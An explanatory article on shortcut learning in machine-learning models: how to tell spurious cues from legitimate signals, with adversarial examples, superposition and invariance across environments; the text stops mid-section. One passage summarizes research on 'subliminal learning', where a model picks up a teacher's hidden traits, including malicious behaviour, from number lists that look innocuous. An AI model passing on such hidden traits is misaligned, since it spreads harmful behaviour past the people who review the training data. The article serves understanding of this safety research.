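# When an unexpected cue in an AI model is a shortcut and when it is a legitimate signal

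## What a cue, a shortcut and a signal are

Machine-learning models learn from examples instead of hand-written rules. To train a model to tell a cow from a camel, developers collect examples with the right answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The ordinary procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes only the average error over the pooled examples. The result is a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs. The rule may use any property of the input that helps to reach the right output. Such a property is called a cue, and it can be something such as the shape of an animal, the color of the ground under it, or a faint trace that the camera left in the pixels.

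Models often succeed by using cues that nobody expected. In some cases the success collapses when conditions change, which reveals that the model relied on a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails at the task its users intended. In other cases the cue is a real discovery. A legitimate signal is a cue that supports the intended task under the conditions of use, whether or not people can perceive it. Both definitions depend on the intended use (the decision, population and setting for which people want the model's output), which a test score alone does not specify.

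### Many rules fit the same examples

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into four classes, each a subset of the one before. It illustrates them with the toy problem of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, while the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right.

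The widest class contains all possible rules, including useless ones. A rule that answers "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel belongs to this class but to none of the narrower ones, because the moons contain white pixels too.

The training solutions are the members of this set that give the right answers on the training pictures. Some of them overfit, which means they are right about those pictures but wrong about new ones of the same kind.

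To catch overfitting, developers set aside a random part of their data and test the model on it. This is an in-distribution test, because the training and test pictures come from the same source. Rules that pass it are called in-distribution solutions. For stars and moons there are at least three, since a model can use the shape, the number of white pixels or the location. Distinguishing between these rules requires out-of-distribution data, which come from a source that differs systematically from the training data. A model that counts white pixels fails when the shapes vary randomly in size, and a model that uses location fails when the shapes appear in new places.

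The innermost class is the intended solution, which here means going by shape. It keeps working when size and location change.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard network with three fully connected layers on the pictures. It easily sorted new pictures of the same kind but did no better than random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to rely on their location. Nothing in the training data showed that location was the wrong cue to use. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over an image. The outcome therefore depends on the model's design as well as the data.

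They concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. If someone wanted a program that sorts pictures by the corner in which an object sits, location would be the intended cue and shape the shortcut, even with the same pictures and labels. For complex problems, users mostly can't write the intended rule down, which is why they turn to machine learning.

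Animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall color, although rats have crude color vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odor. The smell was a shortcut in a study of color vision, but it was a legitimate signal for finding the way through that particular maze.

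### Cows, camels and two senses of "spurious"

The best-known example in this literature comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a hypothetical network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. The network minimizes its training error by simply classifying green images as cows and beige images as camels. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

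That thought experiment has an empirical background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) built a dataset from twenty camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife automatically, to measure how well recognition carries over to places a model has not seen. Geirhos and colleagues describe the failure in real networks, which misclassify cows that appear in unexpected places and might label a lush hillside with no animals a herd of grazing sheep.

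Grass is a risky cue for cows because the two really do often appear together. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. Waterbirds, for example, do appear more often in front of water. But if only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and waterbird exists only in that collection. An artifact is a similar predictive pattern, produced by the measuring or processing method rather than by the thing under study. More careful collection can remove a stray signature, but it doesn't change where waterbirds live, so a developer who wants a model to ignore the water needs a reason other than sampling error. According to the survey, if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and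 the bird's own features would be spurious.

The word "spurious" has two meanings. In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association that is not causal. It may arise by chance or through a confounder, a third factor that influences both the cue and the outcome. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both, but neither causes the other. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model that used nighttime brightness to predict tides might do reasonably well because the relationship is stable. In machine learning, the word often refers more loosely to any association that the developer did not want the model to use.

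Arjovsky and colleagues use a different test. Intuitively, they consider a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They therefore want data sorted by environment, meaning the set of conditions under which it was collected, such as a particular hospital, country or year. A training procedure can then favor correlations that hold across all environments.

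### Why a model takes one cue and leaves another

If shape, size and location all predict the label, the labels alone can't determine which of them a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this using two factors, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input.

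To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data in which each example had a core feature and a potential shortcut feature, each a number $z_i$ whose sign pointed to one of two classes $y$. The predictivity of a feature is then the probability that its sign is right:

$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)).$$

They held the core feature at 0.9 and changed availability by amplifying one feature relative to the other before mixing both into the input. Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would put some weight on the weaker one, so they counted only reliance beyond that optimum as shortcut bias.

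When two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. For example, they showed a clear bias toward a shortcut feature that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. Linear models showed almost none of this bias. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, with some approximations, that a simplified two-layer network has no availability bias if it is linear, but always favors the more available of two equally predictive features if it uses a common nonlinear unit (the ReLU).

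In pictures, a cue's availability can depend on its size. A standard image network favored a large object over a smaller one that predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water behind them, the networks relied on the background more than its predictive value warranted. Shrinking the background or removing its color made them better at recognizing land birds pictured over water and water birds pictured over land. A pasture fills more of a photograph than the cow does, which may be partly why networks rely on grass to recognize cows.

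In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which color, shape, scale and orientation each determined the label perfectly, so no cue was more predictive than another. In the test pictures, the cues conflicted. For example, if small objects had been class 1, triangles class 2 and blue objects class 3, the network's label for a small blue triangle shows which cue it had learned. Three quite different architectures all relied on color, with accuracy near 100% when the experimenters scored the answers by color. In two of them, scoring by any other cue gave accuracy no better than chance. On photographs of faces labeled for age, gender and ethnicity, the networks tended to use ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity, because a network can implement a rule with a short description in far more ways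 than a rule with a long one.

The order of learning is consistent with this account. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose color correlated with their class. The networks learned color quickly, and the digit itself became dominant only later in training.

An easy cue may still serve the people who use the model very well. Its availability explains only how the model came to rely on it.

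### A correlation in the data is not yet a shortcut in the model

A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a model never uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* therefore treats spurious correlations as a property of the data and uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on one.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, compared how strongly patterns are linked to labels in a dataset with how much models rely on those patterns. They used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word "never" is present (an odds ratio of 2.86), but this doesn't show whether a model uses the word. To test whether models rely on such patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava took ten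 surface patterns with a solid statistical link to a label, had a language model edit out each pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and checked whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label dropped.

BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model used the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio of 10.01 was far above that of "never" alone. Ranking the patterns by correlation would have overstated the danger of this one. An acknowledged weakness of the method is that an edit cannot hold everything else in a sentence fixed. Patterns that occurred together were removed together, so part of the effect measured for some of the nine may come from other patterns.

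Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on film reviews, where the candidates were words that go with praise or blame. These words correlated strongly with the label, with average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 words they could test with the data turned out to be a shortcut. They had expected this, because the task measures sentiment and such words therefore correlate with the label for a legitimate reason. The check covered one model and one training run.

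Encoding a cue also differs from relying on it. A model encodes a cue if someone can read the cue out of its internal state, and relies on it if the cue changes the output. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied both with traces that people barely see, such as those left by JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files. They assigned each class of object its own compression setting and varied the probability that an image in that class received it. The stronger the link, the more accurately a simple classifier could read the setting from the network's internal state, and the more the setting interfered with recognizing objects. Networks trained on the original pictures encoded compression strongly in their early layers but less so in the deeper ones. Finding a trace somewhere in a network is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on it.

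The compression traces also show that the same cue can be a shortcut in one task and a legitimate signal in another. Networks that were highly sensitive to these traces were worse at naming objects in ordinary test pictures but better at telling AI-generated images from photographs, a task that requires detecting low-level traces in the pixels.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

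A formal definition might be expected to settle which cues count as shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a clean one. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data the spurious part carries information about the outcome $y$ that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

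The symbol $\perp$ stands for statistical independence, and the bar means "given". The definition can be applied only after someone has specified what deployment will look like, which is usually disputed. Not everyone accepts the definition, either. Li and colleagues observe that the field still lacks a unified formal definition, and they list three competing ones. The first defines a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data shift, the second as a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and the third as a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt.

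Bell and Wang studied the disagreement empirically by reviewing what researchers had written. They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and found 713 open-access papers with at least one citation. From a random sample of 200, they kept 49 relevant papers and added 16 that these often cited. Both read and coded these 65 papers independently, then compared notes and agreed on a codebook. They then applied it to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, for a total of 287. They call the four justifications that recurred "pragmatic frames", because each is a way of judging a correlation by what it does in practice.

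| Ground | The model should use only correlations that... | Papers out of 287 | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) | Which unseen data matter |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) | What exactly the task is |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) | Which harms count |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) | Which people, and whether to imitate them |

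Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition, the one used in statistics. The figures overlap because a paper could fall under several grounds. Bell and Wang quote Geirhos and colleagues under both human-likeness and generalizability. Geirhos and colleagues criticize a rule that ignores shape for failing to capture how humans recognize objects, and they want rules that carry over to the real world.

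The counts describe what authors write when they justify their work, so they don't show that generalizability is the best criterion or causality the worst. Bell and Wang suggest that one practical reason authors neglect causes is that a fixed dataset rarely allows the interventions that would reveal them.

Each ground also involves a hidden choice. Relevance depends on which labels a dataset includes. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, one picture shows a person holding up a tench. The collection has a label for the fish but none for an angler, so only the fish counts as relevant. Generalizability depends on which kinds of data the model is expected to handle, since every correlation breaks in some kind of data. Human-likeness is hard to reconcile with the hope, which Geirhos and colleagues mention for medicine, that a model might do better than people.

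Some cues fail every test, as with the pneumonia model that had learned to recognize hospitals. Others are harder to judge because they pass one test and fail another. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so a mention of such a group is a stable predictor of a toxic comment, but a filter that relies on it will also block harmless posts by and about those groups. A pattern in a scan that no doctor can see fails the test of human-likeness, but it may still generalize, be relevant to the disease and harm nobody.

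## Does a cue have to be one that humans would use?

Human-likeness is the least common of the four grounds that Bell and Wang counted, but it fits a natural reaction to a strange error. When a network labels a panda a gibbon, nobody needs a second dataset to see that something has gone wrong. The argument behind this reaction has three premises:

1. People set the task. "Cat" means what people call a cat, and the labels in a training set record their judgments.
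2. People reach those judgments through particular cues, such as the outline of the animal, and these cues keep working when the lighting, the background or the style of the picture changes.
3. A model that uses other cues will sooner or later depart from people's judgments, most likely in unusual conditions that nobody has tested.

It follows that a cue people would not use is a shortcut, however well the model does in tests.

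### Texture and shape

The best example in favor of this argument is that image networks tend to use texture where people use shape. In 2019 Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues altered photographs so that the two cues conflicted, for example by filling the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these pictures to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

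They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The same kind of network, trained on these pictures, classified by shape about 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on images with many kinds of noise and distortion that were not in its training data, as one would expect if the cues humans use are the stable ones.

Later results make the example less clear-cut. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues found in 2021 that the variety of styles in the training pictures accounted for the extra robustness, and that the stronger preference for shape was a by-product. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues objected in 2025 to the forced choice between two cues. They suppressed one cue at a time and found that networks of this type depend mostly on local shape (small pieces of outline), not on texture. The gap between models and humans on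 the original test has also narrowed, with a Google image model with 22 billion parameters choosing shape 87% of the time in 2023. A mismatch with human vision is therefore a reason to look for a failure, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

### Where people are not the standard

People set the task when it is to recognize cats, but not when it is to predict how a protein folds, because the shape of the folded chain is a fact of nature. Protein folding is the main example in Buckner (2020), *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. When the deep-learning system AlphaFold first entered CASP, a competition in predicting protein structures, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such systems may rely on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread over the whole chain that people cannot grasp. If so, limiting the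 systems to human cues would remove their advantage. The Go program AlphaGo also won with moves that experts would not have played. The range of human cues can also grow, since people have learned with training to see a retinal cue that at first only models could use.

Applying the criterion also requires an accurate picture of how people perform. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics of deep learning often judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Some evidence on vision supports him. One group of researchers made slightly altered pictures that fool people as well as networks, if the people see them only briefly. In other experiments, people looked at nonsense images that networks had confidently labeled and guessed the networks' labels well above chance. The experimenters inferred that the networks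 had captured what things look like to people but could not distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known example, a model classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a faint change to the pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that such alterations exploit cues that really predict the label. Many researchers had thought the errors were aberrations caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

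They call a cue a feature and treat it as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

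A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so it does not favor a tail or ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts the label equally well.

To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. For each training picture, they chose a new class and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They then relabeled the picture with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

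They chose the new classes either at random, which left almost no connection between a picture's visible content and its label, or by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. Under the fixed rule, the visible content did predict the label, but a network that learned to rely on it would call every normal dog in the test a cat.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs from a restricted ImageNet |
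|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The networks were trained only on pictures whose labels looked wrong to a person, yet they classified normal photographs far more accurately than chance.

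In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training pictures that contained mainly the cues used by a network hardened against attack. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted small alterations much better than usual. The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Across five architectures, the original network's adversarial examples more often fooled those that learned more from the altered pictures.

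If this is right, cues that humans don't use may still be useful, even if human cues are the stable ones. Non-robust cues still work on new photographs from the same source, but they fail when an adversary makes changes that people consider too small to matter. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon.

### Are these cues real?

Several researchers replied within months. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that the alterations also contained faint robust cues, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. That leaves most of the effect unexplained by robust cues. The objection is also weaker for the fixed-rule version, because the visible cues there point to the wrong class.

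Wallace (2019) offered a different explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He trained a model on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it too did well on the normal test. The wrong labels were another model's errors, which carried some of what that model had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their own experiment also passed knowledge from one model to another, but replied that in their design only the non-robust cues could have carried it.

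Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. So at least some adversarial examples are just faults in one particular network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separated these bugs from alterations that exploit a cue in the data. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. They classed an alteration as exploiting a cue if it also changed the other networks' answers, and as a bug if it fooled only the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful weak attacks on a standard network were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly exploited non-robust cues.

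Ordinary adversarial examples and those built not to transfer also behave differently under the cropping, flipping, rotation and color changes that are routine in training. After such changes, ordinary examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while those built not to transfer went back to the true label 85.7% of the time. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the original experiment and again got networks that did well on normal photographs, so the result seems secure, though its interpretation is less so.

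*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the result geometrically, using the example of a network that tells cats from guacamole. Natural photographs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. In this model, the network's boundary between the two classes runs along the sheet, dipping just under each cat picture and rising just over each guacamole picture. An attack pushes a cat picture straight down through the boundary, in a direction that has nothing to do with guacamole. A second network, trained on the displaced pictures and their new labels, must draw a boundary that separates them. That boundary again passes under the original cat pictures, so the second network classifies normal cat pictures correctly without having learned any hidden property of cats.

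Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust cues remain useful when a network is trained in a different way. They reasoned that if the cues were real properties of the objects, any good training method should be able to use them. They tested ordinary training with labels and three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, in which a network matches two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modeling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it removes noise. They trained networks on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust cues, fitted a simple classifier on top, and compared its accuracy with that obtained from the original pictures. They scored each type of cue by its worst result across the four methods.

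On CIFAR-10, robust cues scored 0.791 and non-robust cues 0.307. On the earlier measure, which considered only training with labels, they had scored almost the same (0.854 and 0.823). Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust cues are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

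Their result is evidence against the idea that the networks had discovered hidden properties of cats and dogs. The accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured still stands, and a user who only needs labels for normal photographs may not care whether a diffusion model could have used the same cue. The supposedly robust cues were also vulnerable, since a network trained on them in the ordinary way kept only about 12% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks.

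### A by-product of how networks store what they know

A newer explanation locates the trouble inside the network. A layer with $n$ dimensions can represent more than $n$ features, provided that few of them are active at once. The directions that stand for the features then overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$, it adds a little to feature $j$ as well, in proportion to the overlap of their directions:

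$$a_i \,\langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle.$$

On normal inputs, the network can suppress these small leaks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker succeeds by nudging many overlapping features at once, so that the leaks add up. The alteration looks like noise because its features share nothing except their overlap with the target.

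Gorton and Lewis tested this in a small artificial network that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and training it to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they found only signs that training to resist attacks reduces superposition. Nobody yet knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network directly, so it remains unclear whether superposition is the main cause of vulnerability to attacks.

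Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far networks and people diverge in what they accept as members of a class. They repeatedly adjusted random noise until a network confidently assigned it to a class such as "cat", then estimated how many independent ways such inputs can vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural pictures of one class vary in only about 20. CLIP, a model that links images to text, accepted as wide a range of inputs for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range tended to resist attacks better, but even the most resistant accepted far more inputs than people would.

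These measurements strongly confirm that a model that uses cues humans don't use will disagree with human judgment on some inputs. Most of the disagreement, however, is on inputs that look like static and that no camera would produce. Whether this disagreement matters depends on which inputs the model will receive in use.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, measured that dependence. They repeated the experiment with random labels on five collections of medical images. Networks that could learn only from non-robust cues reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50% for guessing. They then compared ordinary networks with networks trained to rely mainly on robust cues, using both normal test images and images degraded by effects such as blur,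 noise and compression.

| Images | Network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Mainly robust cues | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Mainly robust cues | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Using non-robust cues raised accuracy on normal images in every collection and lowered it on degraded images in all but the pneumonia X-rays. Mouton and colleagues conclude that whether a model should rely on these cues depends on where a hospital plans to use it. Their images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the degradation was artificial, so the size of the trade-off in a real clinic is unknown.

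### Green, grue and projectible cues

The dispute over non-robust cues resembles an older one in philosophy, which Buckner uses to clarify it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colors for emeralds after $t$. Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if its past instances support predictions about new cases. Green is projectible and grue is not, but it is hard to say why. The rules for telling stars from moons pose the same puzzle.

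The mention of a time in grue's definition doesn't set it apart from green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before $t$, green after) could define green as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards, and call green the odd one. Goodman concluded that people favor green only because the word is entrenched in their practice, which might be a historical accident.

W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, answered that certain similarities strike people as natural because noticing them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. That gives people some reason to trust the cues that stand out to them, and it is probably the best philosophical support for the human-likeness criterion.

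Buckner points out that this support has limits. Human perception did not evolve to deal with protein folding or particle physics. Quine's argument also justifies trust in natural cues without showing that other cues are not projectible. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually shed the inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever concepts did best in well-confirmed theories. On this view, deep networks might offer science a different starting point. Buckner takes one obstacle seriously, which is that explanations based on cues that humans don't naturally use may never give people a feeling of understanding.

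### Between signal and noise

A cue that predicts well on new data is not noise, and it is tempting to infer that it must be a real property of the thing under study. Buckner objects that it may be an artifact, and he gives these examples:

- A lens flare in a photograph indicates where a light source is and how strong it is. Its rings and streaks depend as much on the lens as on the light.
- When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through one forest on his cycling route reliably set off a visual migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no such migraines anywhere else there, so the aura was a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day. Nobody would call it a property of the forest.
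- The Gibbs overshoot appears when engineers approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Near a sudden jump, the sum shoots past the true value.

The overshoot is the closest to machine learning, because it comes from the processing and not from a lens or an eye. A signal that jumps between $-1$ and $1$ has the approximation

$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

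As the number of waves $N$ grows, the overshoot moves closer to the jump, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump. It is a very good guide to where the jump is but a misleading one to the signal's height. Someone who needs the timing of heartbeats from an electrical recording can use it, but someone who uses the voltage to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

A cue can be a legitimate signal even if people cannot see it. Many birds are tetrachromats, meaning they have four kinds of color-detecting cells in their eyes, while most people have three. Plumage that looks uniformly dark to a person can have strong contrasts for a bird, which may explain the appeal of a mating display. A biologist who dismissed these contrasts because people cannot see them would miss a real feature of the bird.

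Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artifact can depend on the purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his *Star Trek* films. This complicates the meaning of "artifact" more than the question of whether a cue is legitimate. If "artifact" refers only to where a pattern comes from, then a pattern can be an artifact and still serve the intended task, as the overshoot does for heartbeats. A model can safely rely on such a pattern as long as the method that produces it stays the same.

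### Three remedies

Buckner proposes three ways to deal with inscrutable cues, and the later experiments give some idea of how each would fare.

Buckner first wants a theory of how artifacts arise, with a list of types and the design choices that produce each. Researchers have already explained one artifact, the faint checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. They traced the patterns to the step size of one operation interacting with the data, and could then reduce them by changing the operation. Buckner also cites Goh's division of non-robust cues into "ensembles", in which many weak cues combine into one that is useful and robust, and "containments", which mix a robust cue with a useless one. Scientists might keep the ensembles, but they can always replace a containment with the robust cue inside it. If Gorton and Lewis are right, superposition would be a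 more general theory of how artifacts arise, because it traces the noise-like patterns to the way a network packs its features.

Triangulation, a method he borrows from sociology, means asking the same question with several methods and trusting the answers they agree on. But it is hard to know what to vary. Non-robust cues, for example, pass this test when researchers vary the architecture, as Ilyas and colleagues did, but mostly fail it when researchers vary the training method, as Li and colleagues did. Agreement between similar methods may reflect a shared flaw. A cue that only one method can detect may still be real, like the bird's colors.

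The last remedy is causal intervention. If scientists can change what they are studying by changing the cue, the cue is unlikely to be an artifact. Medicine that stops a migraine aura, by contrast, does not change the forest the patient is looking at. If chemists could use deep learning to learn which changes to an interaction fingerprint would produce a particular fold, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is real. Buckner concedes that this requirement may be too strict for some sciences, which settle for patterns that hold across many situations. It is certainly too strict for diagnosis, since a rash is good evidence of measles even though covering it up does not cure the disease.

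*The strangest error*, a blog post from the high-performance computing center in Stuttgart (HLRS), rejects the idea of a theory of artifacts. It argues that such a theory would have to predict which artifacts a system will produce without running the system. Only the trained model picks up exactly these patterns, so a theory that could predict them would be a justified general principle of induction. If Goodman's riddle has no solution, no such principle exists. The post says that artifacts "lurk in the cracks of our inductive generalizations", and that when engineers remove one, another will develop.

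The argument is a good objection to a theory that covers every artifact of every model, but Buckner's proposal is more modest. The checkerboard patterns show that researchers can find the cause of one kind of artifact without solving the problem of induction, just as opticians can predict lens flares without solving it. The claim that new artifacts will keep appearing is harder to dismiss, because even the best defenses, after more than a decade of work, leave networks much easier to fool than people.

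### Owls in the numbers

Language models can learn from cues that no person could spot by looking. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the plain lists and used them to train a second copy of the model, which had no such instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The researchers called this subliminal learning. They also found that a copy trained on numbers from a model that had picked up malicious behavior gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, even though they had removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666.

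The trait generally passed only when both models came from the same base, and so had the same starting parameters. The researchers proved a result that explains why. Suppose two models start from the same parameters and one of them then changes slightly. A small training step that makes the other model imitate the changed model's outputs cannot move it away from the changed model, whatever the outputs are about. In another test, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits by imitating another network's outputs on random noise, but only when both had the same starting parameters.

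Buckner's remedies settle this case fairly clearly. Triangulation across base models shows that the numbers contain no general information about owls and that the pattern is an artifact of the parameters the two models share. Intervention shows that the pattern is still a real cause, because the copy acquires the preference when it trains on these lists but not when it trains on lists from a model without the trait. The theorem partially provides the kind of theory of artifacts that *The strangest error* rules out, because it identifies in advance a condition under which traits will pass from one model to the other.

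Later studies reproduced the effect and looked for its mechanism. Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a model's output layer links certain numbers to certain words, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of particular numbers. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the effect does not need these links. It depends mostly on a few places in the text where models with different preferences would have written different things, and the transfer largely stopped when the researchers left these places out of the training. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect, so this cue, like the faint patterns in photographs, can be disrupted by changes that a person would consider trivial.

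## Does the cue hold across environments?

People distrust a strange cue largely because they expect it to fail when conditions change. Developers can test for this directly, without asking whether a person would have used the cue. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give an example in which most pictures of cows from Ireland show them on grass, while many from India show them on city streets. Comparing the two countries reveals that grass is an unreliable cue for cows. By the same reasoning, the strangeness of a faint trace in a scan hardly matters if the trace predicts a disease equally well in every hospital.

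The test needs data from several environments, but the usual way of preparing data erases the differences between them. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different groups of writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes it easier for a model to do well on the test set, but discards information about which patterns hold for every writer. Arjovsky and colleagues would keep the groups apart. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between cows and green varies, even though it is strong in both places.

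### Worst-case risk and the invariant predictor

The formal version starts from the risk of a predictor $f$ in an environment $e$, which is its average loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

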